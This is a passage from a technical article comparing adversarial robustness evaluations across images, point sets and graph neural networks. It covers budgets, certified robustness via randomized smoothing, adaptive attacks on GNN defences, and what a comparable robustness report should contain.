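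The vastly larger image set doesn't make the image test more severe. Enlarging the picture to 224×224 pixels allows up to about 10¹⁸⁵²¹⁷ images at the same ε, but Tanay and Griffin showed that enlargement alone need not make a classifier more fragile. An attacker also needs only one successful input. Allowing one deletion on the directed version of Cora gives only 5,430 possible graphs, including the original, yet Lu and colleagues found that a single deletion could change the prediction for 580 papers. For point sets with real-valued coordinates, the number of possible inputs is infinite at any budget above zero.

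Both counting inputs and dividing by their size can also wrongly treat two descriptions of the same object as different. If we shuffled Cora's node numbers at random, only about eight of its 5,278 edges would land where the old matrix had an edge. The edge ratio would be almost 200%, although the network of papers and citations would be the same.

### Distance after the best alignment

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) removes these false differences by using the task's symmetries. The symmetries form a group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as all rotations or all renumberings of a graph's nodes. The notation g·x means the input x after the transformation g. A task is equivariant if transforming the input either leaves the correct answer the same or changes it in a known way. A rotated chair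 is still a chair, and renumbering a graph's nodes moves each label with its node.

Starting from an ordinary distance d, they ask for a new distance d̂ that meets three requirements:

1. d̂(x, g·x′) = d̂(x, x′) for every g, so all versions of the same altered object are equally far from x.
2. d̂(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x′), so inputs that were close, such as two noisy measurements, stay close.
3. d̂ is the largest function that meets the first two requirements. Otherwise, a distance of zero between all inputs would qualify.

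Only one function meets all three:

$$\hat d(x,x') = \min_{g} d(x,\, g\cdot x')$$

The first requirement holds because transforming x′ beforehand only changes the order in which the minimum runs through the group. The second holds because the minimum includes the case where x′ is left unchanged. For the third, let γ be any function that meets the first two. Then γ(x, x′) = γ(x, g·x′) ≤ d(x, g·x′) for every g, so γ cannot exceed the minimum.

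The result is the action-induced distance, the difference that remains after the best alignment. For point sets, where g can reorder, rotate and shift the points, it is the registration distance. Shifting the whole sphere by 0.05 gives a matched ℓ2 distance of 1.6 but a registration distance of zero. Moving every point outward by 0.01 gives 0.32 by both measures, because no rotation or shift can undo the expansion.

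For graphs, where g renumbers the nodes, the distance is the graph edit distance, which is the number of edges one must add or delete to turn one graph into a renumbered copy of the other. Schuchardt and colleagues illustrate this with two small graphs that differ by four inserted and four deleted edges. The ℓ0 distance is large for graphs of that size, but the edit distance is zero because the graphs are isomorphic, meaning they are the same after renumbering. In a citation network, renumbering moves each paper's words along with its links, so the distance is generally above zero if two papers exchange links but keep their own words.

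Someone must decide which symmetries the task has. Schuchardt's group point out that ignoring rotation may make sense for outlining cell nuclei but not for reading digits, because a 6 and a 9 would be at distance zero. The scheme also suits photographs less well than point sets, because rotating a picture by ten degrees requires estimating pixel values between the old grid positions, so rotating it back does not restore the original exactly.

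Computing the distance can be hard as well. Deciding whether the graph edit distance is below a given limit is NP-hard. Schuchardt's team avoid the calculation by using a model with the same symmetries as the task. They compare predictions after undoing the transformation, and for such a model

$$g^{-1}\cdot f(g\cdot x') = g^{-1}\cdot g\cdot f(x') = f(x')$$

Renumbering the nodes therefore cannot create a new error. A certificate that a GNN withstands any two edge changes also covers every renumbered version of the altered graphs.

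The team also let a tester assign different weights to adding and deleting edges or words. On Cora-ML, giving additions more weight greatly increased the number of predictions they could certify at a given total weight, while the weight of deletions made almost no difference. This fits earlier evidence that additions do more damage, but it also partly reflects the method's random noise, which deleted 80% of the edges and added only 0.1% of the missing ones, making deletions easier to certify.

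Another line of work combines alignment with relative size. *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2019) bounds how much a GNN's output can change when the graph changes, after the best renumbering. For relative changes, *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (2019) writes the altered matrix of link strengths Ŝ, renumbered by P, as

$$P^{\top}\hat S P = S + (ES + SE)$$

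and measures the change by the smallest error matrix E that satisfies this. *Stability of Flow Models for Graph Signals* (2026) still uses this measure and notes that it makes changes proportionally smaller where links are weaker. That suits errors in measured link strengths better than an attacker's new links. With the node numbers fixed, no E can create a link between two nodes that had none, because their rows in S contain only zeros.

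Alignment removes false differences within one type of data, but it does not convert distances from one type to another. A registration distance of 0.32 is still a length, and a graph edit distance of 263 is still a count of edges.

### One certificate for binary images and graphs

Some images have the same form as a graph. A handwritten digit whose pixels are all either ink or blank is a list of ones and zeros, like an adjacency matrix. In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) certify robustness for both kinds of data with the same procedure and the same pair of budgets. The attacker may turn at most r_a zeros into ones and at most r_d ones into zeros.

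The procedure builds on randomized smoothing, which makes many randomly altered copies of the input, classifies each copy and reports the majority answer. Two similar inputs produce many of the same copies, so their vote shares cannot differ much. If the correct class has a large enough majority on the clean input, it keeps a majority on every input within the budget.

Earlier versions for binary data flipped every entry with the same probability, which fails for sparse graphs. On Cora-ML, a flip probability of only 1% adds about 28 random links per paper, compared with an average of about six real ones, so the random copies contain mostly noise. Bojchevski and colleagues instead flip 0s to 1s with a much smaller probability than 1s to 0s, which is why they call the method sparsity-aware.

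The simplest case shows why the two budgets need separate limits. Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.8 and never adds any, and 99% of the random copies get the correct label. Now an attacker deletes k edges. With probability 0.8ᵏ, the noise would have deleted those same edges from the clean graph, leaving copies just like those of the attacked graph. In the worst case, all the wrong votes come from these copies, so the wrong share for the attacked graph is at most

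$$\frac{0.01}{0.8^{k}}$$

This upper bound on the incorrect share is 44% for 17 deletions and 56% for 18, so the certificate covers 17 deletions. If the attacker adds k edges instead, the noise deletes all of them with probability 0.8ᵏ, leaving a random copy of the clean graph. The correct share is then at least 0.99 × 0.8ᵏ, which is 51% for three additions and 41% for four, so the certificate covers only three additions.

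The team found a similar gap when they certified a graph convolutional network on Cora-ML against changes to the words in each paper's description. The table gives the largest number of changes they could certify, averaged over papers.

| Chance of deleting a word | Chance of adding a word | Deletions certified | Additions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 60% | 1% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
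| 80% | 1% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 80% | 0% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Edge changes were generally harder to certify than word changes, and added edges were the hardest. On black-and-white digits, lowering the chance of adding ink from 20% to 10%, while keeping the chance of erasing it at 20%, allowed many more digits to be certified against erased pixels and about as many as before against added ones.

For a given vote share and noise, the certified numbers depend only on how many entries change in each direction, not on the size of the input or which entries change. A digit and a citation network can therefore receive identical certificates, even though the same number of flipped entries may affect their meaning very differently. Erasing three ink pixels usually leaves a digit readable, while deleting three links may remove all the links a paper has.

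The scale also excludes the usual image budgets. The method can handle colour values with 256 levels, but it counts a change of one level the same as a change of 200. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 54% when an attacker could change one value and 18% with seven. A budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change all 150,528 values by up to four levels each.

### Scales based on the task

Researchers can also compare a budget with a distance that matters for the task. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) criticises researchers for picking budgets without concrete reasons and recommends considering each dataset's characteristics. Twelve of the 22 robustness papers it examined from three leading conferences gave results for only one budget. *TabularBench* (2024), a robustness test for tabular data, uses ℓ2 because nobody had compared the proposed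 alternatives with human judgement or with one another.

One option is to divide the budget by the distance between the closest inputs from different classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured this distance in ℓ∞ for four image collections, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet classes. The last column gives the paper's budget divided by this distance.

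| Images | Budget | Closest training images from different classes | Budget as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 15% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 33% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 3% |

The SVHN and ImageNet figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy pictures. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have the same pixel budget, but on this scale the SVHN budget is more than twice as large.

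The scale has a meaningful limit at 50%, above which the two perturbation sets can overlap, as with the closest 4 and 9 in MNIST. Yang and colleagues proved that below this limit, a classifier that assigns each altered input to the class with the nearest member is fully accurate and fully robust on data separated in this way.

However, a share below 50% doesn't guarantee that labels stay the same. The CIFAR-10 budget is only 15% of the distance, yet Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 attacked images within it no longer fitted their labels. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an input can lie closer to a member of another class than to members of its own. Adding pictures to a collection can reduce the measured distance but never increase it, because a new picture may be closer than the current nearest one.

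In binary data, the distance between inputs with different labels can be almost zero. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found very similar inputs with different labels in five of them, mostly where researchers had converted features to zeros and ones. Cora could have the same problem if two papers on different topics use nearly the same words and cite the same work. A tester would also have to define a distance between two nodes of one graph, since the usual edge budget measures the difference between two versions of the whole graph.

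A second option is to divide the budget by the smallest change that alters the answer of a reference classifier g:

$$\text{share used} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\min\{\,d(x,x') : g(x') \neq g(x)\,\}}$$

At 100% or more, the perturbation set contains an input whose correct label differs from the original's. This scale comes closest to testing whether a budget preserves labels. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) suggests human vision as the reference for images, and Gosch and colleagues could calculate a reference for their artificial graphs.

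Correct labels for altered inputs are hard to obtain. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) defines a successful attack by those labels, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the original label because the correct one is usually missing. People can label a sample of altered pictures, but not the whole perturbation set. A search may therefore miss the smallest edit that changes the correct label, which would make the calculated share too low.

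When a graph has no reference classifier, dividing the number of edits by the node's degree is a rough substitute. It assumes that changing half the links matters equally for a paper whose abstract makes its topic obvious and for one whose abstract is ambiguous.

The third option is to compare the budget with changes that happen without an attacker and leave the correct answer unchanged. These could be differences between two photographs taken a moment apart, differences between two scans of the same object for a point set, or corrections to the database for a citation network. Schuchardt's team took this approach for molecules. They shifted atoms by up to two femtometres (millionths of a nanometre) to represent errors in measurement or in earlier steps of a simulation. They proved that the resulting change in predicted forces would be 2 to 13 times smaller than the models' average error.

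Two versions of the same graph can differ by more links than an attack budget allows. Bojchevski's team used a version of Cora-ML with 2,995 papers and 8,416 links, while the Nettack team used one with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links. The versions differ by at least 435 links, and a 5% budget allows 399 changes on the smaller one. The difference probably comes from how the researchers prepared the data, so it gives only a rough idea of how much a real database varies.

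An example shows how the three scales can give conflicting results. Suppose a tester allows a change of 8/255 for photographs, a two-way Hausdorff distance of 0.05 for point sets and two edits per node for a graph. The distances below are invented. Each is in the same units as its budget, and each percentage is the budget divided by that distance.

| Distance used for comparison | Photographs | Point sets | Graph |
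|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest input from another class | 54/255 (15%) | 0.5 (10%) | 8 edits (25%) |
| Smallest change to the reference answer | 16/255 (50%) | 0.2 (25%) | 3 edits (67%) |
| Size that 95% of ordinary harmless changes stay within | 2/255 (400%) | 0.02 (250%) | 4 edits (50%) |

The graph budget is the largest on the first two scales and the smallest on the third. Many papers gain or lose more than two links in routine updates, yet two edits are most of the number needed to change the reference answer. Both can be true because most new citations join papers on the same topic, whereas an attacker chooses links to papers on a different topic.

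The first scale needs only a labelled dataset and a computable distance, so it is the easiest to apply to photographs. The second needs a rule or a group of people to label altered inputs, and a search for the smallest change that alters the label. The third needs repeated records of the same thing, such as pairs of photographs, repeated scans or copies of a citation database from different dates. Someone must also check that the correct label did not change between records, which is harder for a user account that may have changed hands than for a chair scanned twice.

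## Why robustness scores from different data types do not compare directly

Even if researchers agreed on one of these scales and chose an image budget and a graph budget that were equal on it, the two robustness scores could differ for reasons that have little to do with how robust the models are.

In 2026, the top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for a perturbation budget of 8/255 was still the network from Bartoldson and colleagues, which labels 73.71% of the test photographs correctly under AutoAttack. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues changed 5% of the edges in Cora-ML to attack SVD-GCN, a GNN designed to withstand such changes. The attacked model labelled only 9% of the test papers correctly.

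SVD-GCN was by far the weakest of the eight models in the graph test, and an ordinary graph convolutional network with no defence did much better. The attacker's task also differed between the image and graph tests. The roughly eightfold gap between these percentages therefore does not measure how much more robust image classifiers are than graph classifiers.

### One budget per image, one budget per graph

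In the image test, each photograph has its own budget, and altering one does not affect the others. Tests on point sets work the same way. In the graph test, all the papers share a single budget. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, a budget of 5% of the edges allows 263 changes, or about 0.1 per prediction.

Let n be the number of predictions, and let 1[·] equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The two scores are

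$$\text{separate budgets: } \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x'\in B(x_i)} \mathbf 1[f(x')=y_i] \qquad\quad \text{shared budget: } \min_{G'\in B(G)}\ \frac1n\sum_{v=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f(G')_v=y_v]$$

With separate budgets, the attacker picks the worst input for each prediction, and the tester averages the results. With a shared budget, the attacker must pick one altered graph for all the predictions. If the attacker could choose from the same set of altered graphs in both cases, the score with separate budgets could not be higher than the score with a shared budget, because the attacker could also use the graph that does the most damage overall against each prediction.

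The two scores can differ greatly. An attacker with 263 changes to share among all of Cora's papers could flip roughly 200 predictions, based on the average number of changes Zhang and colleagues needed per flip. An attacker who could make 263 changes against each paper in turn, starting again from the clean graph each time, would flip almost every prediction.

Graph researchers also run tests with a separate budget for each node. In one such test, Mujkanovic's team allowed as many changes as the target node has edges. Summed over all the nodes in Cora, these budgets would come to 10,556 changes, twice the number of edges, because each edge counts towards the degree of both nodes it connects. That total is 40 times the shared budget of 5% of the edges.

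A small shared budget can still do a lot of damage, because one edit can change many predictions. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (journal version, September 2025) includes a task called CLUSTER. Each graph contains six groups of nodes, with one labelled node per group, and the model must predict every node's group. The attacks mostly changed edges at the labelled nodes, and even random changes did noticeable damage.

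Graph classification is closer to the image test, because each graph has its own budget and prediction. In one such task from the same study, each graph is a Reddit thread and the model predicts whether the thread is a discussion.

### Attacks before and after training

The 73.71% and the 9% are both evasion results, since the attackers altered the inputs of trained models. Mujkanovic's team also poisoned Cora-ML before training, and SVD-GCN then scored 24%. The poisoning budget was 2.5% of the edges, compared with 5% for evasion, so the difference between 9% and 24% doesn't show that poisoning does less damage.

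Poisoning can do more damage than evasion on one model and less on another. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test on three citation networks. When Nettack changed one edge, undefended models misclassified an average of 27.76% of the targets under evasion and 32.48% under poisoning. Defences reversed the order. Nettack's average success fell from about 50% in both settings without defences to 32.2% under evasion and 23.56% under poisoning.

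An image score from RobustBench should therefore at least be compared with a graph evasion score. But poisoning is often the more relevant test on a citation network, where training and test papers share one graph, so matching the type of attack may mean using a less realistic test for the graph.

### How well the attacker searches

How far a robust accuracy overstates the truth depends on the attacker's search, and searching over pixels is easier than searching over edges.

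The gradient describes the effect of small changes, which is the kind an image budget allows. To attack an image, the attacker takes a step along the gradient, trims the result to fit the budget and repeats. Gradient attacks on graphs usually treat edges as partly present during the search, as MiBTack does, and choose whole edges afterwards. A change that looks damaging when applied to 0.3 of an edge may do little when applied to the whole edge.

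Graph transformers, in which each node can draw on information from every other node, make the search for strong attacks even harder. Some of them use the length of the shortest path between two nodes, which jumps from one whole number to another when an edge appears. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* had to replace such components with smooth substitutes in five designs before gradients were useful. On the Reddit threads, its attack on one of these designs, SAN, still did less damage than changes found by attacking a graph convolutional network. The tailored search had evidently missed better attacks within its budget.

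Image scores also vary with the attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), one defended network scores 60.44% at 8/255 under a one-step attack and 48.10% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. The network ranked second on RobustBench scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its design lowered the score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* uses the AutoAttack figures and calls this network the most robust.

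RobustBench reduces the risk of such errors by generally accepting only networks that have usable gradients, give the same output each time for the same input and do not run an optimisation before producing an output. Croce and colleagues explain that defences without these properties often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

### Attacks designed for each graph defence

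Mujkanovic's team surveyed 49 defences for GNNs and found that developers had tested almost none of them with attacks that took the defence into account. Usually the developers had attacked a plain graph convolutional network and reused the altered graph to test the defence. Before running any experiments, the team picked seven popular defences that covered different strategies, then designed attacks for each one.

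The table gives results for evasion attacks on Cora-ML. Each score summarises accuracy over a range of shared budgets. A score of 0 means the model does no better than a network that ignores edges, and 1 means perfect accuracy.

| Model | Attack designed for the undefended network | Attack designed for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.40 | 0.29 |
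| GNNGuard | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GRAND | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| RGCN | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| ProGNN | 0.27 | 0.21 |

All seven defences scored higher than the undefended network against the attack designed for that network. Against attacks tailored to each defence, three scored lower than the undefended network and one matched it. GNNGuard fell from second place to seventh. Across all the team's settings, tailored attacks reduced measured robustness by 40% on average.

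SVD-GCN failed because the attackers could predict which edits it would filter out. It replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its main patterns, which removes most of the edits that Nettack makes. Mujkanovic's team estimated how well each possible edit fitted those patterns and made the attack favour the ones that would survive. Many of the resulting edits added links to well-connected papers. The first working attack took three days to develop, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN, which removes edges between papers with dissimilar words.

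Later work has only partly followed the advice of Mujkanovic's group to design attacks for each model. The graph transformer team did so, but Ngo and colleagues assumed that attackers do not know which defence they face, and left out attacks tailored to each defence's core mechanism. GNNGuard was the best defence in their tests on citation networks. With one changed edge, their seven evasion attacks caused it to misclassify only 5.01% of the targets on average.

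The two findings on GNNGuard are compatible, because it may stop attackers who don't know about it and still fail against those who do. Ngo's team ran one attack using the defended models' own gradients, and the results hardly changed. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a defence that discards edges can also hide the gradients an attacker needs. Mujkanovic's team often had to replace or switch off such an edge filter while searching for an attack, then restore it for the final test.

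### Scores without the edges

Because no edge edit can change the answers of a model that ignores edges, Mujkanovic's team used such a model as the baseline for their summary score. If c(b) is a GNN's accuracy at budget b and a is the accuracy of a network that sees only the papers' words, the score before rescaling is

$$\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a\big)\,db$$

where b₀ is the budget at which the GNN's accuracy falls to a. Beyond that point, the model's owner would do better to discard the links altogether.

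For photographs, the equivalent of a model that ignores the edges is a classifier that ignores the pixels. On CIFAR-10 it gets 10% right at any budget, because the ten classes are equally common. A robust accuracy of 60% is therefore far above the baseline for photographs, but it could be no better than the baseline for a citation network, where a model can learn a lot about a paper's topic from its words. SVD-GCN's 9% is below the roughly 14% expected from random guessing among Cora-ML's seven topics. In the Reddit threads, nodes have no features, so a model that ignores the edges has almost no information to use.

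An undefended model is also a useful baseline, because the same robust accuracy could be a large gain over it on one dataset and a loss on another. RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 network is 94.78% accurate on clean photographs and 0% accurate at a budget of 8/255, so any robust accuracy above zero is an improvement. On Cora-ML, however, the undefended GNN did better than several defences at a budget of 5% of edges.

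### Comparing two datasets of the same type

Scores do not compare well even between two collections of photographs with the same image size and budget. At a budget of 8/255, *VanillaBench* reports a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% for RobustBench's CIFAR-10 networks and 32.12% for its CIFAR-100 networks. One training method, with the same network design, scores 67.73% on CIFAR-10 and 39.18% on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, and the method's clean accuracy is also lower there, at 73.85% against 92.16%.

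Graphs vary even more. Ngo's team ran over 453,000 experiments with seven attacks on six graphs. For each test, they tuned the model on separate data, chose 50 nodes that it classified correctly, and attacked them one at a time with budgets of one to five edges. They repeated this three times on each of five random splits of the data.

One of the seven attacks was a deliberately naive baseline that chose edges based on the nodes' features and numbers of links, without gradients or a trained model. The table gives the share of targets that a graph convolutional network misclassified after an evasion attack changed one edge. In the Wikipedia network Squirrel, linked pages often belong to different classes.

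| Attack | Cora | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 69.9% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 1.9% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 62.4% |
| Naive baseline | 13.2% | 24.9% |

Nettack was more than twice as effective as the naive baseline on Cora but much less effective than the baseline on Squirrel, although the baseline's results on Squirrel varied widely between runs. A tester who used only Nettack would conclude that the network was far more robust on Squirrel than on Cora, and one who used PR-BCD would conclude the opposite.

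Setting the budget as a percentage of edges would not make these graphs comparable. In the versions that Ngo's team used, 5% of the edges is 253 changes on Cora, about one for every eleven papers, and 10,853 on Squirrel, about two for every page.

Robustness scores for graphs also depend on which nodes are attacked. Many researchers follow Nettack's developers and attack 40 nodes: the ten the model classifies most confidently, the ten it classifies correctly but least confidently, and 20 chosen at random. Ngo's team added the ten nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest, and reduced the random group to ten. In their poisoning tests on undefended models, only 5% to 28% of the nodes with the most links were misclassified.

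An attack that succeeds on 15% of well-connected nodes and 50% of other nodes would score 50% on a sample with no well-connected nodes, but 43% on a sample where they make up a fifth. The 29.6% for Nettack is also not an estimate of the share of papers in Cora that a single edit can flip, because the team chose 40 of the 50 targets for being extreme in some way.

Well-connected nodes look robust partly because of how Ngo's team set the budget. One edit is equivalent to changing all the links of a node that has one link, but only 1% of the links of a node that has 100. Mujkanovic's team found that the number of edits needed to change a node's classification is usually proportional to its number of links. A budget of one edge per node therefore favours well-connected nodes, and a budget proportional to the number of links largely removes that advantage.

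Even tuning the model can change the result. Ngo's team chose each model's settings by its accuracy on validation data, as a practitioner would. On poisoned graphs, one attack's success against one GNN tuned this way differed by an average of 15.27% from its success against a model with fixed settings. The tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer but sometimes harder on PubMed, a third citation network.

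The graph transformer study uses different budgets for different tasks. Its main comparison of models covers budgets of up to 5% of edges on CLUSTER, 20% on the Reddit threads, and 15% on two collections of news stories. Each news graph shows how users shared a story, and the model decides whether the story is fake. Adding existing users, which changed 2% of the edges, was enough to halve some models' accuracy.

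The ranking of models also changed with the task. On CLUSTER, the transformers were consistently more robust than ordinary GNNs at small budgets, but on the news stories an ordinary graph convolutional network was considerably more robust than some of the transformers. A claim that one design is "more robust at 5% of edges" is therefore incomplete without the name of the dataset.

### What a comparable report would contain

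Others could compare a report with their own results if it gave accuracy over a range of budgets, starting at zero, much as Scionis and colleagues proposed for images. Accuracy at a single budget can conceal large differences between methods, as figures in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) illustrate. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard form of adversarial training gave 46.95% robust accuracy and a form that needs less computation gave 40.23%. At 16/255 the scores were 22.29% and 0%.

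A robustness score should be reported with the absolute and relative size of its budget and what shares that budget. For Cora, "5% of edges" would become "263 added or deleted edges out of 5,278, shared by 2,708 papers". The report should also include the number of predictions that count towards the score. If the tester scores only 80% of the papers, as Mujkanovic's team did on Cora-ML, the same 263 changes come to about 0.12 per scored prediction.

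Graph studies should also report results separately by node degree. Mujkanovic's team chose 20 target nodes from each of six degree ranges for each data split, with the lowest range at one link and the highest at 15 to 25. With separate results for each range, a reader could work out the average for a graph with a different mix of degrees, although the graphs would still differ in other ways.

A robustness report should include the clean and attacked accuracy of an undefended model, and the accuracy of a baseline model that does not use whatever the attacker changes. For an edge attack, this baseline is a network that uses only node features. If the attacker can also change the features, the baseline has to ignore both and may have to give every node the same label. Clean accuracy belongs in the report because robust models can lose some of it. In *VanillaBench*, the robust CIFAR-10 networks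 were on average 7.59 points less accurate on clean photographs than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

Comparing scores also requires an estimate of how often the correct label changes within each budget, because without one a reader cannot tell whether a perfect score would be desirable. For CIFAR-10, people can label a sample of attacked photographs, as Bartoldson's team did. For a citation network, the closest available substitute is an artificial graph with similar numbers of links and a known reference classifier. This gives only a rough idea of how many unchanged answers on the real graph are over-robust.

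Finally, the report should specify whether the attack came before or after training, how the tester chose the targets, and whether anyone designed an attack for the model being tested. Mujkanovic's team argue that people who propose a defence should make a reasonable effort to break it themselves. They also published their altered graphs as a minimum test. A defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust, but passing does not guarantee robustness, since SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test without the graphs designed for it.

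### Comparisons that remain sound

Rankings are most reliable within one dataset and one threat model, meaning the same budget, attack timing and attacker knowledge. The top CIFAR-10 network scores 73.71%, a real improvement on the 70.69% that a 2023 network scored on the same test. Much smaller gaps are less reliable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the photographs and three of AutoAttack's four attacks, and reported scores about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's. That difference is nearly as large as the 0.61-point gap between RobustBench's first and second entries.

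Ranking graph models also requires an equally serious attack on each one. In the table above, GNNGuard scores well ahead of RGCN under the attack designed for the undefended network, but behind it under the tailored attacks. Testing every model on the same altered graph favours those that differ most from the model the attack was designed for.

Researchers can still compare patterns across data types, such as whether robust models tend to be less accurate on clean inputs. For photographs they usually are, but on Cora-ML, Mujkanovic's team found that the defences with higher clean accuracy also had higher robustness scores. Part of this difference comes from the measure, because the team's score includes accuracy at a budget of zero, so higher clean accuracy directly raises it. To test whether photographs and graphs differ in this respect, researchers would have to plot clean accuracy against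 the same kind of robustness score for both.
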